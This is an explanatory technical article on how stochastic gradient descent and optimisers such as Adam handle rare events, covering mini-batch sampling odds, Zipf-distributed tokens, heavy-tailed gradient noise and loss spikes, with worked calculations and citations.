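# Rare events and tail behaviour in stochastic gradient training of neural networks

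## What is being estimated, and what counts as rare?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are the standard methods for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Training starts from random parameters and changes them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Each step uses only a small random sample of the data, because computing the loss on all of it before every step would take far too much computation. Training therefore relies on estimates, and estimates from small samples are least reliable when something important happens only rarely.

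Most examples below come from language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. The usual loss on one token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9.

### The expected loss and its estimates

Write ℓ(w; x) for the loss of a network with parameters w on one example x. The quantity that training tries to lower is the expected loss,

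R(w) = E[ℓ(w; x)],

where E stands for the average over the whole distribution of examples. Nobody can compute this for real text or images, since nobody has the distribution. Engineers have a training set of n examples, and with it the average

Rₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ).

Even that is too slow to compute at every step. So each step takes a mini-batch, a random set of B examples, and computes the gradient of its average loss:

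g = (1/B) Σ ∇ℓ(w; xⱼ).

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and SGD moves the parameters the other way,

w ← w − ηg,

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the B examples come at random from the full distribution, the mini-batch gradient is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average:

E[g] = (1/B) Σ E[∇ℓ(w; xⱼ)] = E[∇ℓ(w; x)]

= ∇E[ℓ(w; x)] = ∇R(w).

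The first line holds because every example in the batch has the same distribution. The second swaps the gradient and the average, which is valid for commonly used losses. Grosse (2021), in *Stochasticity and Parellelism*, a lecture at the University of Toronto, gives the same argument for a finite training set and adds that the variance of the estimate falls as 1/B. The proof does not depend on how often an event occurs, so it holds for rare events too. But it concerns the average over all possible mini-batches, and a training run uses only some of them.

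Whether SGD lowers R or Rₙ depends on where the examples come from. According to the review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), fresh draws from the distribution lower the expected loss R, while repeated draws from a fixed set lower the training-set average Rₙ. A single pass without repeats counts as either until the data run out. Training for large language models is close to a single pass. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, from a corpus that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts at more than 32 trillion, so training used each token about once on average. The distinction matters for rare events because an event missing from the training set adds nothing to Rₙ, and further passes over that set will never produce a gradient for it.

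### What the optimiser does with a gradient

An example that occurs once in a mini-batch contributes 1/B of its own gradient to g. How far this moves the parameters depends on the update rule, and few engineers use plain SGD.

Momentum replaces g with a running average m of recent gradients:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g, then w ← w − ηm.

With momentum β = 0.9, a gradient that appears in only one batch has the same total effect as under plain SGD, but a tenth of that effect comes immediately and the rest over the following steps.

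Clipping limits the size of the gradient and keeps its direction. In the form that *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) introduced, with ‖g‖ for the length of the gradient and c for a limit that the engineer chooses,

if ‖g‖ ≥ c, then g ← (c/‖g‖)g.

Sign descent goes further and throws away the size of every coordinate:

w ← w − η sign(g).

Each parameter with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly η, whether its gradient was large or tiny.

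Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε).

Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them at step t by using m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. All the operations act on each parameter separately. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, the step is g/√g², the sign of g, so sign descent is a limiting case of Adam.

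Kingma and Ba analysed the extreme case of rarity, in which a parameter's gradient has been zero at every step until now. Late in training, Adam's step is then η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), regardless of the gradient's size. This is 3.2η with their default values, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and 0.45η with β₂ = 0.95, the more common choice for language models. Unlike the SGD step, neither is scaled by 1/B. The proof that g is unbiased also does not extend to the updates that Adam, sign descent or clipping produce from g.

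Theorists like to use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam because it is much easier to analyse. The experiments in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) supported this, since taking the sign, with momentum, seemed to account for most of Adam's performance. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, tested the idea more thoroughly by tuning each method separately on language models with 160 million parameters. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). SGD with momentum reached 53.6, sign descent without momentum 36.8, sign descent with momentum 23.2, and Adam 21.9. Sign descent therefore closed 96% of the gap between SGD with momentum and Adam, but only when it used momentum too, and Adam matched its result with three quarters of the training. Results about sign descent are decent but not conclusive evidence about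 Adam.

The newest models don't rely on Adam alone. DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon, an optimiser that rescales the update of a weight matrix as a whole instead of parameter by parameter. It kept a version of Adam for the normalisation weights and for the two parts of the network that hold a separate row of parameters for each token, the embedding at the input and the prediction head at the output. A rare token's gradients are most obviously sparse in those rows. A few months later DeepSeek replaced Adam for those rows too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the replacement, a momentum update with a rescaling step, which needed less memory and did better in the company's tests.

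### Rare data and Zipf's law

Researchers use "rare" and "tail" for at least four different things: infrequent data, high losses, large gradients and seldom-seen failures. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

Infrequent data are inputs or labels that make up a small part of the distribution. Language is the best-studied case. In the 1920s George Kingsley Zipf counted words in texts and found that the second most common word occurred about half as often as the most common one, and the third about a third as often. Zipf's law generalises this pattern to the k-th most common word, whose frequency is roughly proportional to 1/k. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) scales these values to sum to 1, so that token k has frequency 1/(zk), where z = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V and V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary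 of 128,000 tokens, the size that DeepSeek-V4 uses, z is about 12.3.

The table shows this calculation for two mini-batch sizes. Orvieto and Gower's main experiments use 524,288 tokens, and the maximum for DeepSeek's largest V4 model is 94.4 million tokens.

| Rank k | Share of all tokens | Share of ranks 1 to k together | Expected count in 524,288 tokens | Expected count in 94.4 million tokens |
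|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 42,500 | 7,650,000 |
| 10 | 0.81% | 23.7% | 4,250 | 765,000 |
| 100 | 0.081% | 42.0% | 425 | 76,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.0081% | 60.7% | 42 | 7,650 |
| 10,000 | 0.00081% | 79.3% | 4.2 | 765 |
| 100,000 | 0.000081% | 98.0% | 0.42 | 77 |

The numbers in the table are idealised. Kunstner and Bach found the law a reasonable fit to the 10,000 most common words of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. But *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* reports that frequencies fall off much faster among very infrequent words, with an exponent above two instead of one. Real words far down the list may well be rarer than in the table.

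The third column matters most. Each token beyond rank 1,000 makes up less than 0.01% of the text, but together these tokens make up 39%. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a problem that has two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, where a network can do badly on the small class and barely raise its average loss. Under Zipf's law, there are so many small classes that neglecting them all raises the average loss substantially.

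### High losses, large gradients and seldom-seen failures

A rare token can be easy to predict. "Janeiro" is uncommon in English text, but almost nothing else can follow "Rio de", so a decent model will give it a probability near one there, and its loss will be close to zero. A common input can also be in the tail of the losses. For example, thousands of people may ask a model the same question every day and get the same wrong answer.

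A high loss also does not imply a large gradient. A language model's last layer gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is −ln q, where q is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities with one subtracted from the correct token's entry, and the length of this vector never exceeds √2. Cutting q from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the loss from 6.9 to 13.8 but barely changes this gradient. If the gradient for the whole network is enormous, the cause must lie in the layers that compute the scores.

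*SPAM* (2025) tracks the first 1,000 training steps of language models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. The gradients stayed small most of the time, then suddenly became extremely large just as the loss jumped. Odd data explains some of these spikes. The team that trained the OLMo 2 language models often found long passages that repeated the same few tokens in the batches where gradients spiked, and filtering out such passages removed many of the spikes. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also lists cases where the same passage caused a spike in a larger model and not in a smaller one, or in one ordering of the data and not after a reshuffle. DeepSeek's engineers traced their loss spikes to extreme values inside certain layers of the network. So a large gradient depends on the state of the network at that moment at least as much as on the text. It is also an unreliable warning of a high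 loss, since in the training runs of *K2-Horizon* (2026) the size of the gradient over the preceding steps was of little use in predicting whether a loss spike was about to begin.

Finally, some failures are rare outputs of a trained model. A language model draws tokens at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can fail even on an ordinary request. Suppose it answers a common request safely 999,999 times in a million and dangerously once. Its loss on the safe answers is only about 0.000001 higher than if it always answered safely, a difference that won't be visible on any training curve. If ten million people make the request each day, about ten of them will get the dangerous answer.

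How often a word occurs in the data is fixed before training starts, but losses, gradients and failure rates depend on the parameters, so they change during training.

### An event of probability p that costs L

One simple example covers most of what follows. Suppose that an event happens with probability p per sample, and that when it happens it adds L to the loss. If the average loss is otherwise ℓ₀, then

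R = ℓ₀ + pL.

The event can be an infrequent input, in which case p is fixed and training can only lower L, by teaching the network to handle that input. It can also be something the model does, and then training can lower p.

If ℓ₀ = 2, p is one in a million and L = 1,000, the event adds 0.001 to the expected loss, making it 2.001. Even a perfect measurement of this average would look excellent, and it would still look excellent if the event were ten times as common, because the expected loss would rise only to 2.01.

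If L is a million, the event adds 1 to the expected loss, which is a third of the total. Suppose an engineer measures the loss on 10,000 random samples. Almost always, none of them contains the event, and the measured loss is about 2. If exactly one does, it adds 1,000,000/10,000 = 100, and the measured loss is about 102. The estimate is unbiased because the occasional high measurements balance the many low ones, but a single measurement is unlikely to be close to the correct value of 3. The gradient estimate has the same problem, and a training run that never samples the event can't learn from it. How often this happens depends on how the number of samples compares with 1/p.

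The ordinary loss of a language model will rarely produce so large an L. A model that guesses uniformly among 128,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.8 per token, so at p = one in a million, a single token that it has failed to learn adds about 0.00001 to the expected loss. Infrequent tokens matter to the average because there are so many of them. A single rare event matters only if its loss is huge, usually because people have judged the outcome to be very bad and have put that judgement into the loss. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) discusses such a case, a dangerous event that SGD may never sample during training. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, can also change p. If it makes a one-in-a-million event a one-in-a-thousand event, the same L adds a thousand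 times as much to the expected loss.

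## How often does a mini-batch contain a rare event?

Suppose that each example contains the event with probability p, independently of the others. One example lacks the event with probability 1 − p, and a batch of B examples lacks it with probability (1 − p)ᴮ. So

P(the batch contains the event) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ,

which is close to pB when pB is well below 1.

The average wait follows from this. Write π for the probability above and W for the average number of steps until the event appears. One step always passes, and with probability 1 − π the wait then starts afresh:

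W = 1 + (1 − π)W, so W = 1/π ≈ 1/(pB).

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) uses the same formula for the gaps between appearances of a rare token. These gaps vary a lot, with half shorter than about 0.69/(pB) steps and one in twenty longer than 3/(pB).

A run of T steps uses BT examples, so it misses the event completely with probability

(1 − p)ᴮᵀ ≈ exp(−pBT),

because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The expected number of sightings is pBT.

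With a batch size of B = 1,000 and T = 100,000 steps, a run processes 100 million examples. An event with probability p = one in a million per example appears about once every 1,000 steps, or about 100 times in the run. The chance that the run never includes it is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

If p is one in a billion, the average wait is a million steps, ten times the length of the run. The expected number of occurrences is 0.1, and 90.5% of runs contain none. Even across ten independent runs, there is a 37% chance that the event never occurs. If the event adds L = one billion to an example's loss, it adds pL = 1 to the expected loss. The average loss over the run's 100 million examples rises by 0 in 90.5% of runs, by 10 in 9.0% and by 20 or more in 0.5%, so the rise in a single run never equals the expected rise of 1.

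Whether an event counts as rare depends on the size of the run. In the 33 trillion training tokens of DeepSeek's largest V4 model, a one-in-a-billion token would appear about 33,000 times. Such a run would be more likely than not to miss a token only if the token were rarer than about one in 50 trillion. But if the event spans a whole conversation, each conversation counts as only one sample, so there are far fewer samples.

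Rare words also cluster in real text, so their occurrences are not independent. If a surname occurs ten times in every document that mentions it, the number of documents containing it is a tenth of the number of occurrences, and the chance of missing it rises to about exp(−pBT/10).

### The error of a sampled frequency

Let X be 1 if a sample contains the event and 0 if not. The natural estimate of p from N samples is the share that contain it,

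p̂ = (X₁ + … + X_N)/N,

and its average is exactly p. Since X² = X, the variance of a single X is E[X²] − E[X]² = p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging N independent samples divides this by N. The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) derives this for engineering failures, such as a bridge collapsing in an earthquake, and shows that a relative error of δ requires N = 1/(pδ²) samples. A 10% error requires 100/p samples, which would contain the event 100 times on average. In the run above, the relative error in the measured frequency is about 10% for the one-in-a-million event and 316% for the one-in-a-billion event.

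The formula depends only on the expected number of sightings, pN. The size of the network and the complexity of the event make no difference, which Beck and Zuev consider the main strength of plain sampling. A more severe event, with a larger L, is no easier to measure, because L multiplies both the event's contribution to the loss and the error in that contribution.

A cleverer argument could not show that fewer samples are enough for plain sampling. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) points out that p̂ can only take the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. If pN is tiny, none of these is close to p, since zero is off by 100% and 1/N is many times too large.

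### Guessing zero

Compare sampling with someone who takes no samples and always answers zero. The guesser's squared error is p², and the average squared error of sampling is p(1 − p)/N. Guessing wins when

p² < p(1 − p)/N, which means p < 1/(N + 1).

Wu and colleagues report this crossover in tests on random networks, where sampling did worse than a guess of zero once the probability fell below 1/N. In the example with p = one in a billion and N = 100 million, the mean squared error is 10⁻¹⁸ for guessing zero and 10⁻¹⁷ for sampling. Sampling also gives zero most of the time, but when it doesn't, its estimate is at least ten times p.

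An estimate of zero is still useless. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that an estimate of a tiny probability is meaningful only if its error is small relative to that probability, and the relative error of zero is always 100%. Squared error is a poor measure here because it ignores relative error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, discuss alternatives such as the Itakura–Saito loss, p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. This loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they propose one that penalises zeros heavily but stays finite.

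The same comparison applies to gradients. Suppose that every example with the event has the same gradient u. The event should then contribute pu to the gradient, but a batch with K such examples contributes (K/B)u. If p is below about 1/B, deleting the event's gradient from every batch would reduce the expected squared error of each step, but the network would never learn from the event. Sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps, while the error from deletion is the same at every step.

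If p lies between 1/(BT) and 1/B, a batch contains the event less than once on average, but the model can still learn from it over the whole run. The one-in-a-million event is in this range, and the one-in-a-billion event is below it. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) derives a bound with the same structure for the squared gradient of a rare token. One term is proportional to p/B and comes from the token's random appearances in batches, and the other is proportional to p² and comes from the average gradient. If the other factors are similar, the p/B term is larger when p is below 1/B.

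### Why an unbiased estimate is usually wrong

When pN is below about 0.69, N samples will more likely than not contain no rare events, so the median of the estimate p̂ is zero. Lam and Meesena (2026) start from this problem with plain sampling in *Safe Start*. Most of the distribution of p̂ is then at zero, but a long, thin right tail brings its mean up to p.

Losses that take many different values can behave the same way. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) mentions heavy-tailed distributions in which 92% of observations fall below the mean. The sample average of such a distribution converges to the mean, but this takes orders of magnitude more data than usual.

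Engineers normally judge an estimate p̂ by its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), which they compute from the same data. If a run misses the event, p̂ and its standard error are both zero, so the estimate is wrong but appears exact. A count of zero does still allow a proper upper bound on p.

### What batch size changes

Suppose an engineer has 100 million examples to spend and p is one in a million. The table compares three batch sizes.

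| Batch size B | Steps T | Expected sightings | Expected batches with the event | Average wait | Weight of one sighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 steps | 1/100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 steps | 1/10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 1.6 steps | 1/1,000,000 |

The expected number of sightings and the chance of never seeing the event both depend only on BT. The fourth column is T(1 − (1 − p)ᴮ), a formula that *Private Learning with Public Features* (2023) uses to count how many batches contain a given item. The value in this column falls at the largest batch size because some batches then contain the event more than once.

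Under SGD, each sighting moves the parameters by ηu/B. If u stays roughly constant, the expected total movement is

pBT × ηu/B = pTηu.

B cancels, so with a fixed number of steps, a larger batch produces more sightings that each count for less, and the same total push arrives more smoothly. With a fixed number of examples, a larger batch means fewer steps, so the total push shrinks unless the engineer raises the learning rate. The usual remedy is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies η by the same factor as B. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) explains it as restoring the learning rate per example. The rule fails once B is large enough, because training diverges if the learning rate is too high.

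Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *CowClip*, tested this on Criteo, a dataset of 41 million advertising records with many rare user and product ids. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one. Increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 8,000 lowered AUC by 3.21 percentage points when the learning rate stayed the same, and by 0.20 when it was scaled linearly with batch size. They then kept only the three most frequent ids in each field and merged all the others into one, which reduced these drops to 0.28 and 0.01. Merging also discards information (AUC at the smallest batch size fell from 80.8% to 75.0%), but this is fairly good evidence that rare ids caused most of the drop in AUC at the larger batch size.

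Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They argue that the learning rate for rare ids should stay the same because a batch s times as large is about s times as likely to contain a given rare id. For SGD with averaged gradients, this overlooks the fact that each appearance also counts for 1/s as much. The advice may still suit optimisers such as Adam, whose steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient.

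If L is huge, seeing the event can do as much damage as missing it. In the example with L = one billion, a single sighting raises the average loss of its batch by a million. Lam and Meesena's experiment is a clean example of the problem. They used SGD to find the value x that a normally distributed number Z exceeds with a tiny probability p, by minimising

x + E[max(Z − x, 0)]/p.

The gradient from one sample is 1 if Z is below x, and 1 − 1/p if Z is above it. Almost every sample moves x down slightly, and a rare one moves it up a lot. Lam and Meesena found that plain SGD went outside the range of their chart even from a well-chosen starting point. They had to make its batches 10,000 times as large to match the stability of a version with better sampling.

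### Missing from the batch, the training set or the distribution

A larger batch contains the event more often but, as *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) notes, does not change how rare the event is in the dataset. It therefore matters whether the event is missing from the mini-batch or from the dataset itself.

If an event is missing from a batch but present in the training set, the only effect is a delay. Engineers often shuffle a training set and go through it without repeats, so every example appears exactly once per pass and exp(−pBT) no longer applies. *The Impact of the Mini-batch Size on the Variance of Gradients* (Qian and Klabjan, 2020) shows that for a random batch drawn without repeats from n examples, the variance of the batch gradient is proportional to (n − B)/(B(n − 1)). This variance is zero when the batch is the whole training set, but it measures only deviation from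 the training-set average Rₙ, which may itself be far from the expected loss R.

An event of probability p is missing from a training set of n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn), which is about 90% for n = 100 million and p = one in a billion. Only new data can help then, because further passes repeat the same examples. In most of the remaining cases, the set contains the event exactly once. Its frequency in the training set is then one in 100 million, which is ten times too high, and further passes don't correct this.

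Finally, the event may be missing from the distribution that supplies the data. For example, no amount of text collected up to 2025 will contain reports of what happened in 2026. In this case p is zero during training but positive in use, which is an extreme case of distribution shift, and only a different source of data can supply examples. If a dataset contains no examples of an event, an engineer can't tell from the dataset alone whether p is zero or small.

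When the rare event is a possible output, its absence also affects training. In Kar's simplest model, which predicts tokens without any context, SGD lowers a token's score by ηr at every step, where r is the probability the model gives to that token. Each appearance of the token raises its score by η/B, and the two changes balance on average when r = p. If the token never appears, its score only falls, and by less at each step as r shrinks. In this model r falls roughly as 1/(ηT), so doubling the length of training only halves it. Training therefore slowly suppresses unwanted outputs that are absent from the training set, but it also suppresses legitimate words that the set happens to lack.

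### When common cases cover an unseen event

A network can handle many events it has never seen. It can form the past tense of an unfamiliar regular verb because thousands of common verbs follow the same rule, but it can't do this for an unfamiliar irregular verb, because nothing in the common data determines the answer.

Larsson (2026), in *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets*, has a model in which one can calculate how much the common data teach. The outcome is the sum of a common feature's effect, a rare feature's effect and noise. The common feature is present in half of all examples, independently of the rare one. When the rare feature is very rare, the expected error on examples that contain it is approximately

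⅛ × (error in the common effect)² + ½ × (error in the rare effect)².

Common data can remove the ⅛ term, but only examples with the rare feature do much to reduce the other term. Suppose the common effect is 1 and the rare effect is 0.1. An untrained model, with both effects set to zero, has an error of 0.125 + 0.005 = 0.13, and learning the common effect alone removes 96% of it. If the common effect is 0.1 and the rare effect is 1, the error is 0.501 and learning the common effect alone removes only 0.25% of it.

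Larsson then asked whether rescaling the features to give rare examples more influence helps when the training budget contains one to four of them on average. Even with the best learning rate and stopping time for each method, rescaling helped when the rare effect was larger than the common one and hurt when it was smaller. Rescaling also gives the noise in the rare examples more influence. The calculation assumes that the features are independent and their effects add up, but in a real network the rare feature may change what the common ones mean.

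Wu and colleagues warn that a model trained with SGD may fail to account for a danger that was never sampled. They are right about dangers that, like the past tense of an irregular verb, can't be inferred from other examples. But if common examples already teach the network to refuse a whole class of harmful requests, it may well refuse an unseen member of that class too.

The probability of an event too rare to observe can also be estimated from the probabilities of the more common conditions it requires. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing the catastrophe once would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The post's rough count for estimating the three conditions separately and multiplying is three million samples, which is too few for a reliable estimate. With a million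 samples for each condition, each has a 37% chance of never appearing, and the product is zero about 75% of the time. Using a hundred times as many samples would reduce the relative error to about 17%, and the total of 300 million would still be far below 10¹⁸.

These estimates assume that the three conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, the catastrophe could be billions of times as likely as the product of their probabilities, and a few hundred million samples without one would show only that it is rarer than roughly one in a hundred million.

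## When are gradients heavy-tailed, and what does clipping remove?

A quantity X has a power-law tail if, for large x,

P(|X| > x) ≈ Cx^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is called the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, doubling x cuts the probability by a factor of only 2.3. Under a normal distribution, going from five standard deviations to ten cuts it by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

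Whether the variance is finite depends on

E[X²] = ∫ 2x P(|X| > x) dx.

For large x the integrand is about 2Cx^(1−α), and its integral is finite only if α is above 2. A distribution with a power-law tail of index 2 or less therefore has infinite variance.

Infinite variance would make large batches much less useful. With finite variance, the error of an average over B examples shrinks as B^(−1/2), so halving the error takes four times as many examples. With a tail index α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks as B^(−(1−1/α)), so for α = 1.2 halving it takes 64 times as many.

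A rare event with probability p and gradient size u adds at most about pu² to the variance. This is finite for any u, so a single such event does not make gradients heavy-tailed in this sense. A power law requires arbitrarily large events, with larger ones being less likely.

### The dispute over infinite variance

Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) claimed in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that gradient noise, the mini-batch gradient minus the gradient on the whole training set, has infinite variance. They trained small image classifiers and estimated the tail index α at 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Larger batches barely changed the estimate.

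The estimator assumes that the noise follows an α-stable distribution. Suitably scaled sums of infinite-variance draws converge to distributions of this kind, and α = 2 gives the normal distribution. A sum of K independent α-stable draws is typically K^(1/α) times as large as one draw, so α can be estimated by comparing the average log size of such sums with that of single draws.

Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, pointed out two flaws. The estimator means little if the noise is not α-stable to begin with, and it treats all the coordinates of the gradient as independent draws from one distribution. A simple calculation shows how much the second flaw can matter. Suppose every coordinate has perfectly normal noise, but a random 1% of them have a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1. With sums of K = 10,000 coordinates, the estimator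 gives

1/α = ½ + (2.31 − 0.05)/ln 10,000 ≈ 0.75,

where 2.31 is the logarithm of the root-mean-square standard deviation and 0.05 is the average logarithm. The estimate of α is about 1.3, although the true value is 2.

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested directly whether the noise was normal. They drew 1,000 mini-batches at a time and projected the noise onto 1,000 random directions. The noise looked normal throughout training with batches of 4,096, only early in training with batches of 256, and at no point with batches of 32. Sums of α-stable draws keep the same α, so if the noise had been α-stable with batches of 32, it should not have looked normal with batches of 4,096.

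Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, offered a convincing explanation of the disagreement. They froze a small network with 62,006 parameters and recorded its gradients on 5,000 mini-batches of 100 images. The gradients of different parameters on a single mini-batch passed a test for a power law in 82% of cases. The gradients of a single parameter across mini-batches never passed that test, and they passed a test for normality in 67% of cases. Şimşekli and colleagues had mostly measured how gradient size differs between parameters. Mini-batch error is the variation across mini-batches, which had no power-law tail.

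The remaining third of the parameters fitted neither description. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) had also concluded that the noise was neither normal nor α-stable. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) found that averaging over 30 images was enough to make the gradient of one output weight look nearly normal, but warned of heavy tails where gradients are sparse. Rare tokens and rare features produce sparse gradients, and these tests are poor at detecting them. If an event occurs in one batch out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 batches has a 90% chance of missing it, and a sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance.

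Another objection to heavy-tailed noise is that a finite training set has only finitely many possible mini-batches, so at any fixed parameter values the noise is bounded and its variance is finite. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also reported finite variance during training. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance* (2026) acknowledges that it is "rather unclear" what heavy tails would mean for repeated passes over a fixed dataset, and studies only fresh data.

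Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, say that researchers still debate whether heavy tails are present in specific tasks and how to detect them. Armacki, Bajović and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization*, still cite many experiments as evidence for heavy tails. The original claim that mini-batch noise at fixed parameters has infinite variance looks wrong for ordinary batch sizes. Enormous gradients do occasionally occur, but they don't require infinite variance.

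### How bounded gradients can produce a power law

*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban et al., June 2020) and *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (June 2020) shifted the explanation for heavy tails from the data to the training process. Each SGD update depends on the current parameters, so random effects multiply over many steps.

Take a single parameter w with loss ½hw², where the curvature h varies from example to example. The gradient is hw, and a step gives

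w ← (1 − ηh)w.

Suppose ηh is 0.5 for three quarters of the examples, which halves w, and 3 for the rest, which doubles its size and flips its sign. The size of w then takes a random walk in powers of two, with a probability of ¼ of going up and ¾ of going down. By the standard result for such walks, the chance of ever reaching 2ᵏ times the starting size is (¼ ÷ ¾)ᵏ = 3⁻ᵏ. Writing x = 2ᵏ gives

P(w ever grows by a factor of x) = x^(−log₂ 3) ≈ x^(−1.58).

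If ordinary bounded noise keeps restarting the process, the long-run distribution of w has a power-law tail with α = 1.58 and infinite variance. At any fixed w, the gradient takes just two values. The heavy tail comes from unlucky runs of common examples, so the argument about finite training sets does not rule it out. Freezing the network before measuring, as Xie and colleagues did, would miss this tail.

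Real networks are not linear, so this growth must eventually stop, and the power law can hold only over a limited range of sizes. That range may still include values large enough to ruin a training run.

### When does the loss spike?

*Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) applies the same idea to loss spikes, using large-deviations theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. The network has one hidden layer of n units and takes a single number s as input. The target output is always zero, and each batch contains one example.

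In the linear version of this network, a step on example i multiplies the prediction by about 1 − ηλsᵢ², where λ measures the curvature of the loss. If example i has probability pᵢ, the logarithm of the prediction's size changes per step by an average of

D = Σ pᵢ ln|1 − ηλsᵢ²|.

If D is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If D is negative but ηλs² exceeds 2 for the largest input, a spike is possible but not certain. The chance that the loss grows by a factor of R is then roughly R^(−θ/2), where θ is the positive solution of

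Σ pᵢ|1 − ηλsᵢ²|^θ = 1.

If ηλs² is below 2 for every input, the loss can't spike at all. The analysis covers values of ηλs² up to 4.

In one of their examples, the input is 1 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, and ηλ = 0.4. The two inputs multiply the prediction by 0.6 and −2.6, so D = 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 2.6 ≈ 0.08. Because D is positive, a spike will occur. Gradient descent on the full dataset would multiply the prediction by −0.68 at every step and converge smoothly, so random sampling alone causes the spike.

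Large spikes in the loss become much less likely when the larger input is rarer. If that input has probability 0.1, D is −0.36 and θ is exactly 2, so the loss has about a one in a thousand chance of growing a thousandfold. If it has probability 0.001, θ is about 7.2 and the chance drops to about 2 in 100 billion. Each large input raises the loss by a factor of only 6.8, so a thousandfold rise takes several of them in quick succession. So in this model, a rare example is unlikely to cause a large spike on its own.

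The spikes are also useful, because once the loss reaches about n/η, the curvature λ falls and training usually settles in a flatter region. Gess and Heydecker prove that, apart from exponentially unlikely events, their network's curvature can fall substantially only through such a spike.

The theory is consistent with the OLMo 2 team's observation that the same passage can cause a spike in one model and not in another, since an example's effect depends on the current curvature. But the proofs cover only shallow networks with one input, including some with ReLU activation, so they don't justify using D to predict spikes in a large language model trained with Adam.

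### What theory guarantees for a single run

Older convergence theorems for SGD bound the average error over many runs, but a company that trains a very expensive model only once cares more about the probability that its run fails.

The average over runs can also be misleading, because it can be infinite even when most runs go well. Armacki, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Deviation Upper Bounds and Improved MSE Rates of Nonlinear SGD*, cite a proof that with infinite-variance noise, the mean squared error of plain SGD diverges for any choice of learning rates, even on the loss ½w². A single step makes the error infinite, because it adds η² times the variance of the noise.

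Bajovic, Jakovetic and Kar (2023), in *Large deviations rates for stochastic gradient descent with strongly convex functions*, studied plain SGD with light-tailed noise on bowl-shaped losses with a single minimum. They found that the probability of being more than a given distance from the minimum falls exponentially with the number of steps. The rate depends on the whole distribution of the noise, whereas the usual analysis of mean squared error uses only its variance.

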